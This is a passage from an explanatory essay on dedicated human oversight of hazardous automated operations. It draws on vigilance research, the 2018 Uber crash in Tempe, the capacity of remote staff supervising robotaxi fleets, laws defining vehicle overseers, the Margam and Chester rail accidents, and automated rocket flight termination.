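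The flight simulator experiments support giving the watcher more to do as part of the monitoring itself. People who also had to handle tracking and fuel management monitored worse, while people given a richer display kept up their monitoring better. This suggests giving a bored supervisor more to check about the fuel they are watching and keeping unrelated work, such as payroll forms, away from them. Employers have several ways to do this or to shorten the watch.

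**Short watches and rotation** have the best support. Mackworth found that a half-hour break could reduce or remove the decline. In another early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched a clock like Mackworth's while responding to flashes of light. A 30-second pause every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in both tasks. A refuelling crew could easily take such pauses, since there is a natural gap after each assembly is down and the gripper is open.

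A telephone call also helped Mackworth's volunteers, although a rule requiring undivided attention would normally forbid the supervisor to take one. The call probably helped by breaking the monotony, which an employer can do just as well by stopping the crane or sending a relief supervisor. The relief needs time to learn the state of the work, so the handovers needed to rotate supervisors every ten minutes could do more harm than the fresh attention does good.

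**Required call-outs.** Making the watcher speak or write at regular points is easy and common, but there is little evidence that it works. Bainbridge pointed out that plants traditionally made operators keep a log to hold their attention, and that people can write down numbers without noticing them. Hospital double checks have a similar weakness when one nurse tells the other the answer. A call-out probably works better if the supervisor has to report something they can't guess. For example, the supervisor could read the fuel's serial number from the camera before looking at the move sheet, instead of answering "correct" to a colleague's reading, which doesn't require looking at the fuel.

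Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, handed an automated monitoring task back to the person for ten minutes in the middle of a session, either for everyone at a fixed time or only for people whose monitoring had been poor. Both versions improved detection after the automation took over again. The same approach would suit a control room where an operator can safely run part of the process by hand. It would not suit a refuelling supervisor, because nobody would be supervising while they operated the crane.

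Checking can also become a burden. Bainbridge cites a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

**Planted errors and feedback.** If people miss errors because they are rare, an employer could make them more common by planting harmless ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that increased detection of rare targets was to insert bursts of trials in which targets were common and tell people how they had done, but this also increased false alarms.

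More false alarms are a real drawback at an airport, where each one means opening a bag. On a refuelling deck, an unnecessary stop might delay work by only ten minutes, so the trade-off looks better there. Planting errors safely is harder, though. Airport scanners can show a picture of a weapon that isn't in the bag, but nobody should put a real fuel assembly in the wrong slot to test the supervisor's attention. Bainbridge adds that artificially raising the rate of computer failures would teach operators to distrust the computer. Putting a wrong serial number on a practice move sheet before the shift starts would be safer, but it would test supervisors when they expect a test.

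Urging volunteers to be especially attentive made no difference in Mackworth's experiments, but later work on motivation is a little more hopeful. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, but frequency had a stronger effect than reward when the rarer targets carried the higher rewards. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports gains from people's own interest in the task and from misleading them about how well they were doing. An employer could hardly mislead a licensed supervisor this way, because the supervisor would stop believing any feedback after finding out.

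People also differ in how quickly their attention drifts. *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* lists stress, motivation and a tendency to mind-wander among the reasons. A foreman who has worked with the candidates probably knows which of them can stay interested in the two-hundredth fuel assembly, but a written licence examination won't reveal this.

### What the post costs

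The fourth premise is that the cost is limited, but providing cover for breaks can double the staffing. Suppose fuel moves take 60 hours in an outage and the plant works 12-hour shifts. Keeping one supervisor on deck at all times takes five shifts of work, or ten if a second qualified person alternates with the first every half-hour. Either is a small amount of work for a plant that moves fuel once every eighteen months, and the plant could save most of the second person's time by pausing the crane for each break.

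An operation that never stops needs several people for each post. Filling one post all year takes 8,760 hours. A person who works 1,800 hours a year covers about a fifth of that, so each post needs five people, or ten if two people alternate every half-hour. A hundred machines with one watcher each would need 500 to 1,000 people, nearly all of whom would spend nearly all their time seeing nothing go wrong. Giving each person several machines would cut the wage bill but divide their attention, which the rule exists to prevent.

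## Supervising automated vehicles

A car at 45 miles an hour travels about 20 metres a second, so the person overseeing it can't stop first and think afterwards, as a refuelling supervisor usually can. The overseer of any machine can prevent harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time before harm.

The time available to prevent harm begins at the first visible sign of trouble. The time needed to act includes the time the machine takes to reach a safe state, such as a car's braking time.

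Suppose a refuelling bridge is carrying an assembly towards an obstruction at 6 metres a minute, and the supervisor can first see the problem when the obstruction is 2 metres away, which leaves 20 seconds. A supervisor who takes 5 seconds to notice the problem, 5 to understand it and 3 to stop the bridge has 7 seconds to spare, and there is no need to hurry once the bridge has stopped.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 60 metres ahead of a car travelling at 45 miles an hour. If the driver takes one second to notice and half a second to decide, the car travels 30 metres before braking begins. Hard braking on a dry road takes about another 22 metres, so the car stops about 8 metres short of the pedestrian. If a glance at a phone delayed the driver by another half a second, the car would travel about 10 metres further and hit the pedestrian.

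### How long people take to take over

People need longer to respond if the car has been driving itself. The 2025 review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious input. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies and found that average takeover times were typically a little under three seconds, but ranged from less than one second to almost twenty.

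*Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) used 519 of those averages to build a prediction model. It lists 18 variables that influence takeover time, including the driver's age and mental load, the type of alert, the urgency of the situation and any other task the driver was doing.

These figures probably make human overseers look better than they are. A driver's first touch of the brake or wheel isn't necessarily the right response, and an average doesn't show how long the slowest drivers took. Most importantly, a request to take over spares the driver much of the work of noticing a problem. If the software doesn't detect the problem, it can't send a request, and the driver has to notice it unaided.

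### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. This was the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for 19 minutes with its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. The sequence below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

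| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Still looking down |
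| 1.5 | The software classifies her as an unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and plans a path around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | The software detects an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still held back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the software begins a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | The software disengages | Turns the wheel |
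| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected Herzberg early but never correctly predicted her path. Its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a marked crossing. The software also discarded her earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, so it kept treating her as a new object with no history of movement.

Uber built in the one-second delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. Even after the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not to make the collision less severe.

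This design required an operator who was already watching and reacting. An operator who relied on the alert had 0.2 seconds to take over, less than a tenth of the time a takeover typically takes.

Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg moved. Its emergency braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided her in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also found that a standard model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

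An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash too. NTSB investigators found that nothing blocked the view and that the street lighting was good enough. They estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

That estimate looks cautious. The investigators seem to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time available. But at the braking rate the police measured, the car would have stopped within about 70 feet, a distance it covered in little more than a second at full speed. The operator could therefore have started braking later than estimated and still stopped in time.

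### What the operator was doing

Vasquez looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. On the first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. According to records, her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no activity at the time. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, NHPR reported. Authorities maintained that she was watching the show.

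If the operator was reading work messages and Uber expected her to do so on the road, Uber had given her a second task, whereas watching television would have been her own choice.

Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each Uber test car. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. In September and October, Uber gave both jobs to one person after fitting a tablet that could log an event with a tap or two. This allowed the company to run more test cars.

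The remaining operator had to watch both the road and the software, keep hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and log events soon after they happened. Logging meant briefly looking away from the road.

Vasquez hadn't needed to use the tablet for the last 19 minutes of the trip, so logging didn't cause this crash. Losing the second person probably mattered more, because a colleague in the passenger seat would have seen where she was looking. Uber's pairs were also less likely to loaf than most people who share a watch, because the two had different jobs and each could see whether the other was doing theirs.

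The job also encouraged automation complacency. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Her three weeks of training had included driving exercises with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. These exercises may have taught her how to respond to a pedestrian, but they could not keep her watching for one on her 74th trip.

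### Uber's oversight and the aftermath

Every test car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Uber couldn't document how often they checked, and said checks usually followed a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Catching that many with so few checks suggests the problem went well beyond one person. NTSB investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

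The agency concluded that the probable cause was that Vasquez, distracted by her phone, failed to monitor the road and the software. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

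Uber stopped road tests the next day. When it resumed them in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it had changed both the job and the car:

| | Before the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Checks on attention | Occasional review of recordings | A camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds and notifies a supervisor |
| Time at the wheel | Up to 10 hours, with a break after at most 4.5 | Up to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |
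| Top test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off while Uber's software drove | On |
| Uber's response to an emergency | Waits one second, then brakes hard only if that can prevent a crash | Brakes at once, even if only to reduce the severity |

The lower speed may have helped the operator most. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 25 miles an hour needs less than a third of the distance it needs at 45. The operator also has almost twice as long before the car reaches a given point.

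Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car without a second employee. Prosecutors had already declined to charge the company.

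The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. That describes a dedicated overseer better than it describes the job Uber had created. Still, the case only partly fits Elish's moral crumple zone, because Vasquez had the authority to take control and, if she had been watching, probably enough time. But Uber controlled the staffing, the hours and the checks on attention, and it decided to leave emergency braking to her.

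### From one car to many

To save on wages, companies want each person to help many vehicles. Robotics researchers estimate how many robots one person can handle with a measure called fan-out, which Olsen and Goodrich proposed in 2003. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives a formula equivalent to

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it. Dividing neglect time by interaction time and adding 1 estimates the maximum number of robots one person can supervise. The added 1 is the robot receiving help while the others work alone.

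If each vehicle needs 30 seconds of help after every 10 minutes alone, the fan-out, or number of vehicles one person can supervise, is 600/30 + 1 = 21. The person helps all 21 in turn, which takes 630 seconds, and the first vehicle then needs help again. This works only if each request arrives just as the previous one is finished and the person never rests.

Real requests bunch together, so vehicles sometimes have to wait for help. A simple queueing model assumes that requests arrive at random, once every 10 minutes per vehicle on average, and that help takes 30 seconds on average but varies. If the person helping is busy for a fraction *u* of the time, the average wait before help begins is 30 × *u*/(1 − *u*) seconds.

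| Vehicles | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 10 seconds |
| 10 | 50% | 30 seconds |
| 15 | 75% | 90 seconds |
| 18 | 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 9.5 minutes |
| 20 | 100% | No stable average, because the queue keeps growing |

In practice the queue for 20 vehicles can't grow forever, because a waiting vehicle doesn't usually send another request. But by the time the queue stops growing, much of the fleet may be standing still, and the person supervising it will be working almost without a break, which tends to impair judgement.

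Measured limits are well below 21, though they come from different tasks. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes user studies by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of adding simulated robots levelled off at about 8. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work that put the number at 8 to 12.

*FleetScape* (2026) calculates fan-out for a drone fleet, which allows a rough comparison. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Half of these interactions were take-offs, which took about 5 seconds, and the rest took 38 or 51 seconds, depending on the task. Dividing the interval by the average interaction time gives a fan-out of roughly 9 to 12 drones, but this estimate also ignores waiting time.

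*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimated from single-robot trials that one person helping ten robots would be busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time on average, depending on the task. The paper cautions that these averages put no upper limit on how many alerts arrive at once or how long a robot waits.

Sharing requests among several people shortens the wait. In the same model, vehicles wait an average of 10 seconds when two people share 20 of them, compared with 30 seconds when each person has their own ten. But whoever answers may know nothing about the vehicle's last few minutes, and so take longer to understand the situation.

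Sharing staff across vehicles also works less well when many vehicles need help for the same reason. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, said afterwards that its cars had sent a spike of requests for confirmation and that the backlog had delayed some answers. A company that staffs for average demand will have too few people to handle such a spike.

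### Remote help for robotaxis

Waiting for help is acceptable only if the vehicle can stay safe in the meantime. Robotaxi and driverless truck companies say their vehicles can. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven of these companies how they used remote staff. Aurora (2026) replied that if nobody answers a request from one of its driverless trucks, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway.

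Waymo's remote agents answer questions from the car's software rather than continuously watching any vehicle. An agent answers within seconds, then returns to a pool to wait for the next request. Waymo told the senator in its letter that the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers, and can reject the advice it receives.

A remote agent who responds to the software's requests for help couldn't have prevented the Tempe crash. Uber's software didn't detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, so a request sent then would have arrived too late. A remote agent can help with problems the software detects early enough to request help, but the software has to handle the rest itself.

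The companies organise the work differently:

| Company | What remote staff can do | Hours and breaks | Limits on distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice, but not drive | 12-hour shifts, with lunch and other breaks | Limits on irrelevant conversation and personal devices |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices, but not drive | Shifts of 7 hours 45 minutes, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch | Phones out of reach, no general web browsing |
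| Tesla | Give advice and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Typically 7.5 hours of active work, two 15-minute breaks and lunch | Software that detects inattention |

May Mobility's schedule fits the evidence on vigilance best, because its breaks are frequent and fixed. But the vigilance experiments tested only people who watch continuously, and answering occasional questions is a different job. For remote staff, the harder part may be understanding an unfamiliar scene quickly after a quiet spell.

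Waymo's *Advice Not Control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provided over 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, though not every vehicle is on the road at once. If 70 agents are always on duty, that comes to 11,760 agent-hours a week, or a little under two minutes per ride. The average attention per ride must be lower, because those hours include idle time and work such as responding to collisions.

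Outsiders can't calculate the workload because all seven companies refused to say how often their staff help, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Motional told the senator that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This suggests the software has improved at handling these obstacles, but the total number of requests could have risen or fallen.

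The report also criticises differences in latency, the delay on the connection between vehicle and agent. Waymo's one-way latency was 150 milliseconds for agents in the US and 250 for those in the Philippines, who make up about half of its remote workforce. At 45 miles an hour, a vehicle travels about 2 metres in the extra tenth of a second. This would matter for someone steering remotely, but it matters much less for an agent who takes several seconds to read and answer a question. Long or unpredictable delays are more worrying because the agent can be looking at a scene that has already changed.

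Wrong advice from remote agents may be the greater danger. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The companies say their software would reject unsafe advice, but Waymo's software did not reject it in this case.

A refuelling supervisor's main power is to stop a movement, whereas a remote agent can often allow one to begin. A tired or rushed agent can do harm by approving a movement too readily, which is more likely when other vehicles are waiting. A company can reduce this risk by having the car stay where it is when the agent is unsure, and by not judging agents mainly on how quickly they work.

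Tesla's remote driving comes closer to direct supervision. Staff may take control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and the software limits them to 10 miles an hour. At that speed a car covers about 4.5 metres a second and can stop within a couple of metres once the brakes are on, so a remote driver has a reasonable chance of meeting the time condition. Waymo has a more limited tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, and said in February that nobody had used it outside training.

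### How the law defines the overseer

Laws differ on who is responsible when nobody is driving. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving creates a role for an individual, the technical supervisor. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the equivalent responsibility to a licensed operator, which will normally be a company. California's 2018 driverless testing rules describe a remote operator, and US rules for small drones require a remote pilot in command.

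| Rules | Qualification | Vehicles per person | Other duties | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: technical supervisor | Technical qualification, driving licence and training, under a 2022 ordinance | No fixed limit | No general ban | Must be able to deactivate the driving system |
| Britain: licensed operator | Left to licensing regulations | No limit in the Act | No ban in the Act | The operator must detect and respond to problems |
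| California: remote operator in driverless tests | Suitable driving licence and company training | No fixed limit | No general ban | Optional: may be able to drive or bring the vehicle to a safe stop |
| US small drones: remote pilot | Federal certificate, usually after a written test | One, unless regulators waive the limit | No general ban | Must be able to direct the aircraft |

None of these rules bans other duties the way the rule for loading nuclear fuel does. The drone rule comes closest because it normally prohibits a pilot from flying two aircraft at once, but it wouldn't prohibit the pilot from answering email.

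The German post is closer to a dedicated oversight role than the others are. The law requires the technical supervisor to be a person with relevant technical knowledge who is available and can switch the system off. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously and can attend to other things until it signals that it needs a decision. The vehicle can propose a manoeuvre for the supervisor to approve, and must be able to reach a safe state by itself.

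Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving. Uber's car in Tempe would not have qualified, because Uber had put Vasquez in it to do exactly that. The definition makes it harder for a company to call a car self-driving while quietly relying on someone to catch its mistakes.

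Some British vehicles will still have a *user-in-charge*, a person on board who must take over when the vehicle signals. The Act requires the system to give that person enough time to prepare, to keep driving safely in the meantime, and to deal safely with a failure to respond. This effectively makes the time condition law, though regulators still have to decide how many seconds are enough. The average takeover time would be too short, because many people take longer.

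California requires less of a remote operator than of a test driver in the car, who must either be driving or be actively monitoring and able to take over at once. During driverless tests, however, the company must continuously monitor the vehicle's status and the communication link. In April 2025 the state proposed new rules that distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants. Nuro wrote in a March 2026 letter that the state reviews the company's California-based remote assistants and adds them to its permits, so regulators can at least identify who they are.

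US drone rules are moving from licensing individuals towards licensing organisations. Current rules generally require the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight, and operators need a waiver or other approval to fly it out of sight. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules for routine flights beyond line of sight. Companies would appoint an operations supervisor, responsible for the whole operation, and flight coordinators to oversee flights. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. This would make it easier for one person to oversee several drones, but safety would depend more on the company's own training and staffing.

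Senator Edward J. Markey's inquiry found no federal standards for remote assistance on US roads. Markey has also urged federal safety officials to investigate the practice, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). His office announced a bill to set standards for where remote staff work, what qualifications they need, how long the connection delay may be and what companies must report. The announcement doesn't mention a limit on how many vehicles one person may help. A single national limit would be hard to justify, because the right number depends on how often the vehicles request help and how safely they can wait. A limit on waiting times, tested on days when many vehicles request help at once, would address the risk more directly.

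## Where the human watcher has been removed

For some dangerous steps, regulators or operators have removed the human watcher. British track gangs have largely stopped using lookouts who rely on their eyes alone, onboard computers decide whether to destroy a rocket, and a US rule that took effect in April 2026 drops the requirement for a dedicated supervisor during one kind of refuelling. Before a watcher is removed, somebody has to show that something else will do the watcher's job or make it unnecessary.

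### Two deaths at Margam

On the morning of 3 July 2019, six track workers went to Margam in South Wales to maintain a set of points, the movable rails that switch trains between tracks. They worked for Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure. Trains were still running. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) reconstructed the morning in *Track workers struck by a train at Margam, Neath Port Talbot* (2020).

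Under British rules, as under the US ones, a lookout has no other duty and must not take part in the work. The man responsible for the gang's safety correctly worked out that the job needed two lookouts, one near the gang and one further up the line to signal an approaching train with a flag. He appointed both, and both signed the form. According to uncorroborated witness evidence, the acting team leader then decided that the distant lookout wasn't necessary, and the man responsible for safety didn't object. The distant lookout joined the work on the points.

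At about 9.30 the gang took a break and then split into two groups of three. The remaining lookout went with the man responsible for safety to work on some rail joints about 170 metres away. The other three returned to the points with a powered wrench and had nobody to watch for trains.

The driver of a London train sounded the horn about 18 seconds before reaching the three workers and applied the emergency brake about nine seconds before. All three were almost certainly wearing ear defenders, and later measurements showed that they couldn't have heard the horn. The train was still moving at about 50 miles an hour when it killed the acting team leader and the man who had signed on as distant lookout.

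An attentive lookout beside them would probably have saved both. The driver could see the workers from 662 metres away, roughly 20 seconds before the collision, and a lookout could have warned them by touch despite their ear defenders. But British rules require workers to be in a safe place at least ten seconds before a train arrives, and a train at the line's 90 mph limit covers 662 metres in about 16 seconds, leaving only about six seconds to give the warning, stop the wrench and step clear. This is presumably why the job needed a second lookout further away.

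The six had worked on the railway for between about 15 and more than 40 years, so inexperience doesn't explain the accident. The gang lost its protection by walking off in two directions, without anyone formally cancelling it. RAIB also found that nobody challenged the way the work was being done, probably because of the dynamics within the group.

The paperwork was also weak. The plan was for the signaller to close the line between 12.30 and 15.30, but an option in the planning software called "parallel" also allowed work with lookouts during those hours. Neither arrangement covered the morning. The maintenance the three were doing at the points was unnecessary, though they didn't know it.

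### Why a watcher ranks low

Safety engineers rank protections in a *hierarchy of controls*. The best is to remove the hazard, and the next best is to replace it with a smaller one. Engineering controls, such as barriers and automatic cut-offs, rank third, followed by administrative controls, such as procedures, training and supervision, and then protective clothing. A lookout is an administrative control, which leaves the hazard unchanged and depends on several people acting correctly every time a train passes.

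Network Rail's own safety standard applied this idea to track work. It listed 25 systems of protection in eight levels, with a closed line at the top and a lookout without technical aids at the very bottom. In simplified form:

| Protection | What has to go right each time a train comes |
|---|---|
| The signaller closes the line | Nothing, as long as the line stays closed |
| Equipment that the train itself sets off | The equipment detects the train, and the workers get clear |
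| A lookout who operates warning equipment | The lookout notices, the equipment works, and the workers get clear |
| A lookout with a flag, horn or touch | The lookout notices, every worker gets the message, and the workers get clear |

The ranking makes sense even if people are equally careful under every system, because the safer systems give them fewer chances to fail. Suppose 30 trains pass during a job and a lookout's warning fails once in 10,000 trains. The chance of a failure is then about 0.3%. Closing the line instead has two risky steps, taking the line over and handing it back. If people make a mistake at each step once in 10,000 times, the chance of a failure is 0.02%, or 15 times lower.

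There are objections to treating the ranking as absolute. Closing a line stops its trains, so gangs have to do more of their work at night, when they are tired and can't see as well. Some work is also easier with trains running. For example, staff who tighten the fastenings on a set of points learn a good deal from watching how the track moves under a passing train. And when a closure fails, the workers are in more danger than a gang with a lookout, because nobody is watching for trains.

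Network Rail's standard let planners choose a lower-ranked system if a higher one would take disproportionate effort. This is reasonable for any single job, but over thousands of jobs it favours using lookouts, who need no equipment, no gap in the timetable and no agreement with the signaller.

Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), served improvement notices on Network Rail in the month of the accident and pressed it to stop using lookouts without technical aids. RAIB's chief inspector, Simon French, said in *Track workers struck by a train at Margam* (2020) that 44 investigations over 14 years had repeatedly identified the same areas for improvement.

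The Margam accident suggests a better reason for withdrawing these lookouts than lapses in attention, since the lookout there may have been attentive to the group he was with. If lookouts are allowed, a gang with work to do at nine o'clock and no line closure until half past twelve will be tempted to start early with a lookout. Banning lookouts removes that option, which ranking them below closures only discourages.

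Network Rail had largely stopped using unaided lookouts by 2022. Track gangs now do more of their work on closed lines and rely more on warning equipment where trains are still running. The wider reforms were slow. A year after the investigators published their findings, Stewart (2021), in *RAIB Report*, wrote for ORR that ten of their eleven recommendations were still being implemented and the eleventh was progressing. ORR closed the second recommendation in February 2024, according to Stewart (2024), in *RAIB Report*.

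A fall in near misses would be weak evidence that the new methods are safer per hour of work. If gangs spend half as much time on open lines, their near misses there should halve even if the lookouts are no better than before. A fair comparison would count errors per hour under each system, including every train that a signaller let into a closed section by mistake.

### When the closed line isn't closed

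The accident at Chester, Pennsylvania, on 3 April 2016 shows how a closure can fail. Amtrak, the US passenger railway, had taken one track out of service for 55 hours so that a machine could vacuum up the old stone beneath it. The adjacent track stayed open to trains at up to 110 miles an hour, according to the NTSB's *Amtrak Train Collision with Maintenance-of-Way Equipment*. Workers sometimes needed that track for a backhoe (a mechanical digger), and relied on *foul time*, a period when the dispatcher keeps trains away.

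The day foreman took over from the night foreman that morning. The NTSB found that the two didn't transfer the foul time, clear the track or hold a job briefing. The dispatcher therefore had no reason to hold trains back, and the crew had no reason to expect a train. One hit the backhoe at about 99 miles an hour, killing the backhoe operator and a track supervisor. SMART Union (2017), a rail workers' union that published the agency's findings, reports 39 injured. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Obstruction Collision of Amtrak Train 89* reports 41 injured and a speed of 102 miles an hour.

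At Chester, the kind of protection that usually replaces a lookout failed. The accident is sometimes grouped with lookout accidents, but the NTSB's statement of probable cause doesn't mention a lookout. A lookout would have struggled there anyway, because a worker who needs ten seconds to get clear must be warned 25 seconds before the train arrives, including the 15 that US rules add. At 110 miles an hour, the train is then still about 1.2 kilometres away, and a man in a backhoe may need much longer to get clear.

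Amtrak required a backup that depended less on anyone's memory. A *supplemental shunting device* connects the two rails electrically, as a train's axles do, so the signalling system treats the track as occupied and holds other trains back. The foreman had no such device, but if the crew had fitted one, the signals should have protected them even after the foremen failed to hand over the foul time.

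A railway that stops using lookouts has to maintain whatever replaces them and check it at every handover. These checks are needed because people on site can't tell by looking that a track closure has lapsed, whereas they would notice a missing lookout.

### Ending a rocket's flight

A rocket launched from Florida starts within reach of towns and beaches. For decades, a range safety officer watched each flight and could destroy the rocket by radio if it threatened people on the ground. The officer's screen showed limit lines around populated areas and the point where the rocket or its debris would land if the engines stopped at that moment. If the predicted impact point reached a line, the officer sent the destruct command.

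The range safety officer sometimes had to act after a flight was already lost. When the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, its two booster rockets kept flying, out of control. The officer destroyed them about 37 seconds after the breakup.

The officer has too little time to act, because the predicted impact point moves much faster than the rocket drifts. Otherwise the role looks ideal for dedicated oversight, since the step lasts only a few minutes and the officer has no other duties and explicit power to stop it.

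Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a rocket at height *h* that is climbing at speed *v* takes

t = (v + √(v² + 2gh)) / g

seconds to fall to the ground once its engines stop, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. For a rocket 50 kilometres up and climbing at 800 metres a second, that is about 210 seconds. Suppose that a stuck engine nozzle now pushes it sideways and adds 20 metres a second of sideways speed every second. Each second of delay moves the impact point another 20 × 210 metres, or about 4.2 kilometres. An officer who takes three seconds to notice, decide and press the switch lets it move almost 13 kilometres. A computer that takes a tenth of a second lets it move about 400 metres.

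The people who draw the limit lines have to allow for this delay. When a human makes the decision, the line must be many kilometres further from the town, so the officer may have to destroy a rocket that would have missed the town. A faster decision allows routes that would otherwise be too close to land.

In an automated flight safety system, computers on the rocket work out its position and speed from satellite navigation and motion sensors. They compare the result many times a second with limits that engineers loaded before launch. If the rocket crosses one of these limits, the system cuts the engines or fires explosive charges without approval from anyone on the ground.

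Whether a person or a computer makes the decision, US launch rules (Part 450 of the aviation and space regulations) require a flight safety system to end a flight when valid data show that the rocket has crossed a safety limit. The system must also end the flight if the rocket is approaching conditions that could disable the system while the rocket can still endanger people. If tracking data are lost, the system may wait only until the rocket could have reached a limit.

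Under the rule on lost data, a fault on the ground can lead safety officials to destroy a healthy rocket, as happened to Rocket Lab's first Electron in May 2017. The rocket was on course about four minutes after leaving New Zealand when officials lost its data and ended the flight. Rocket Lab traced the fault to a contractor's misconfigured ground equipment. An on-board system avoids this failure because it doesn't rely on a data link to the ground, although it can still lose its navigation signal.

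The change in Florida came on 19 February 2017, when a SpaceX Falcon 9 flew with the automated system in charge. On earlier launches, the system had made decisions but could not carry them out, and people kept control. This is a good way to test a replacement for a human watcher, because engineers can compare the two on real flights at little extra risk. However, few rockets go off course, so most of these flights test only whether the system leaves alone a rocket that is flying correctly.

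For flights on which a failure could do the most harm, the US rules require a design reliability of 0.999 with 95% confidence. Demonstrating that by flying would take about 3,000 independent trials without a failure (the smallest *n* for which 0.999ⁿ is no more than 0.05), which is more than any launch company could fly. Companies therefore test the parts under more heat, vibration and shock than they expect in flight, simulate many failures and duplicate the components. Two independent units that each work 97% of the time give a combined reliability of 1 − 0.03², or 0.9991, if no single fault can disable both.

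The test also has to cover the physical action that the automated system triggers. In April 2023, SpaceX's first full Starship lost control over the Gulf of Mexico. The automated system correctly sent the command to destroy the rocket and the charges fired, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break apart. SpaceX then strengthened the system and qualified it again.

People still make many of the decisions about these flights, but they make them before launch. They draw the limit lines, check the software and the data loaded into it, and decide whether the rocket may launch. An officer watching a screen might notice a misplaced limit line, but a computer will enforce it exactly as drawn, so the check before launch has to catch the mistake.

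### Two classes of reactor

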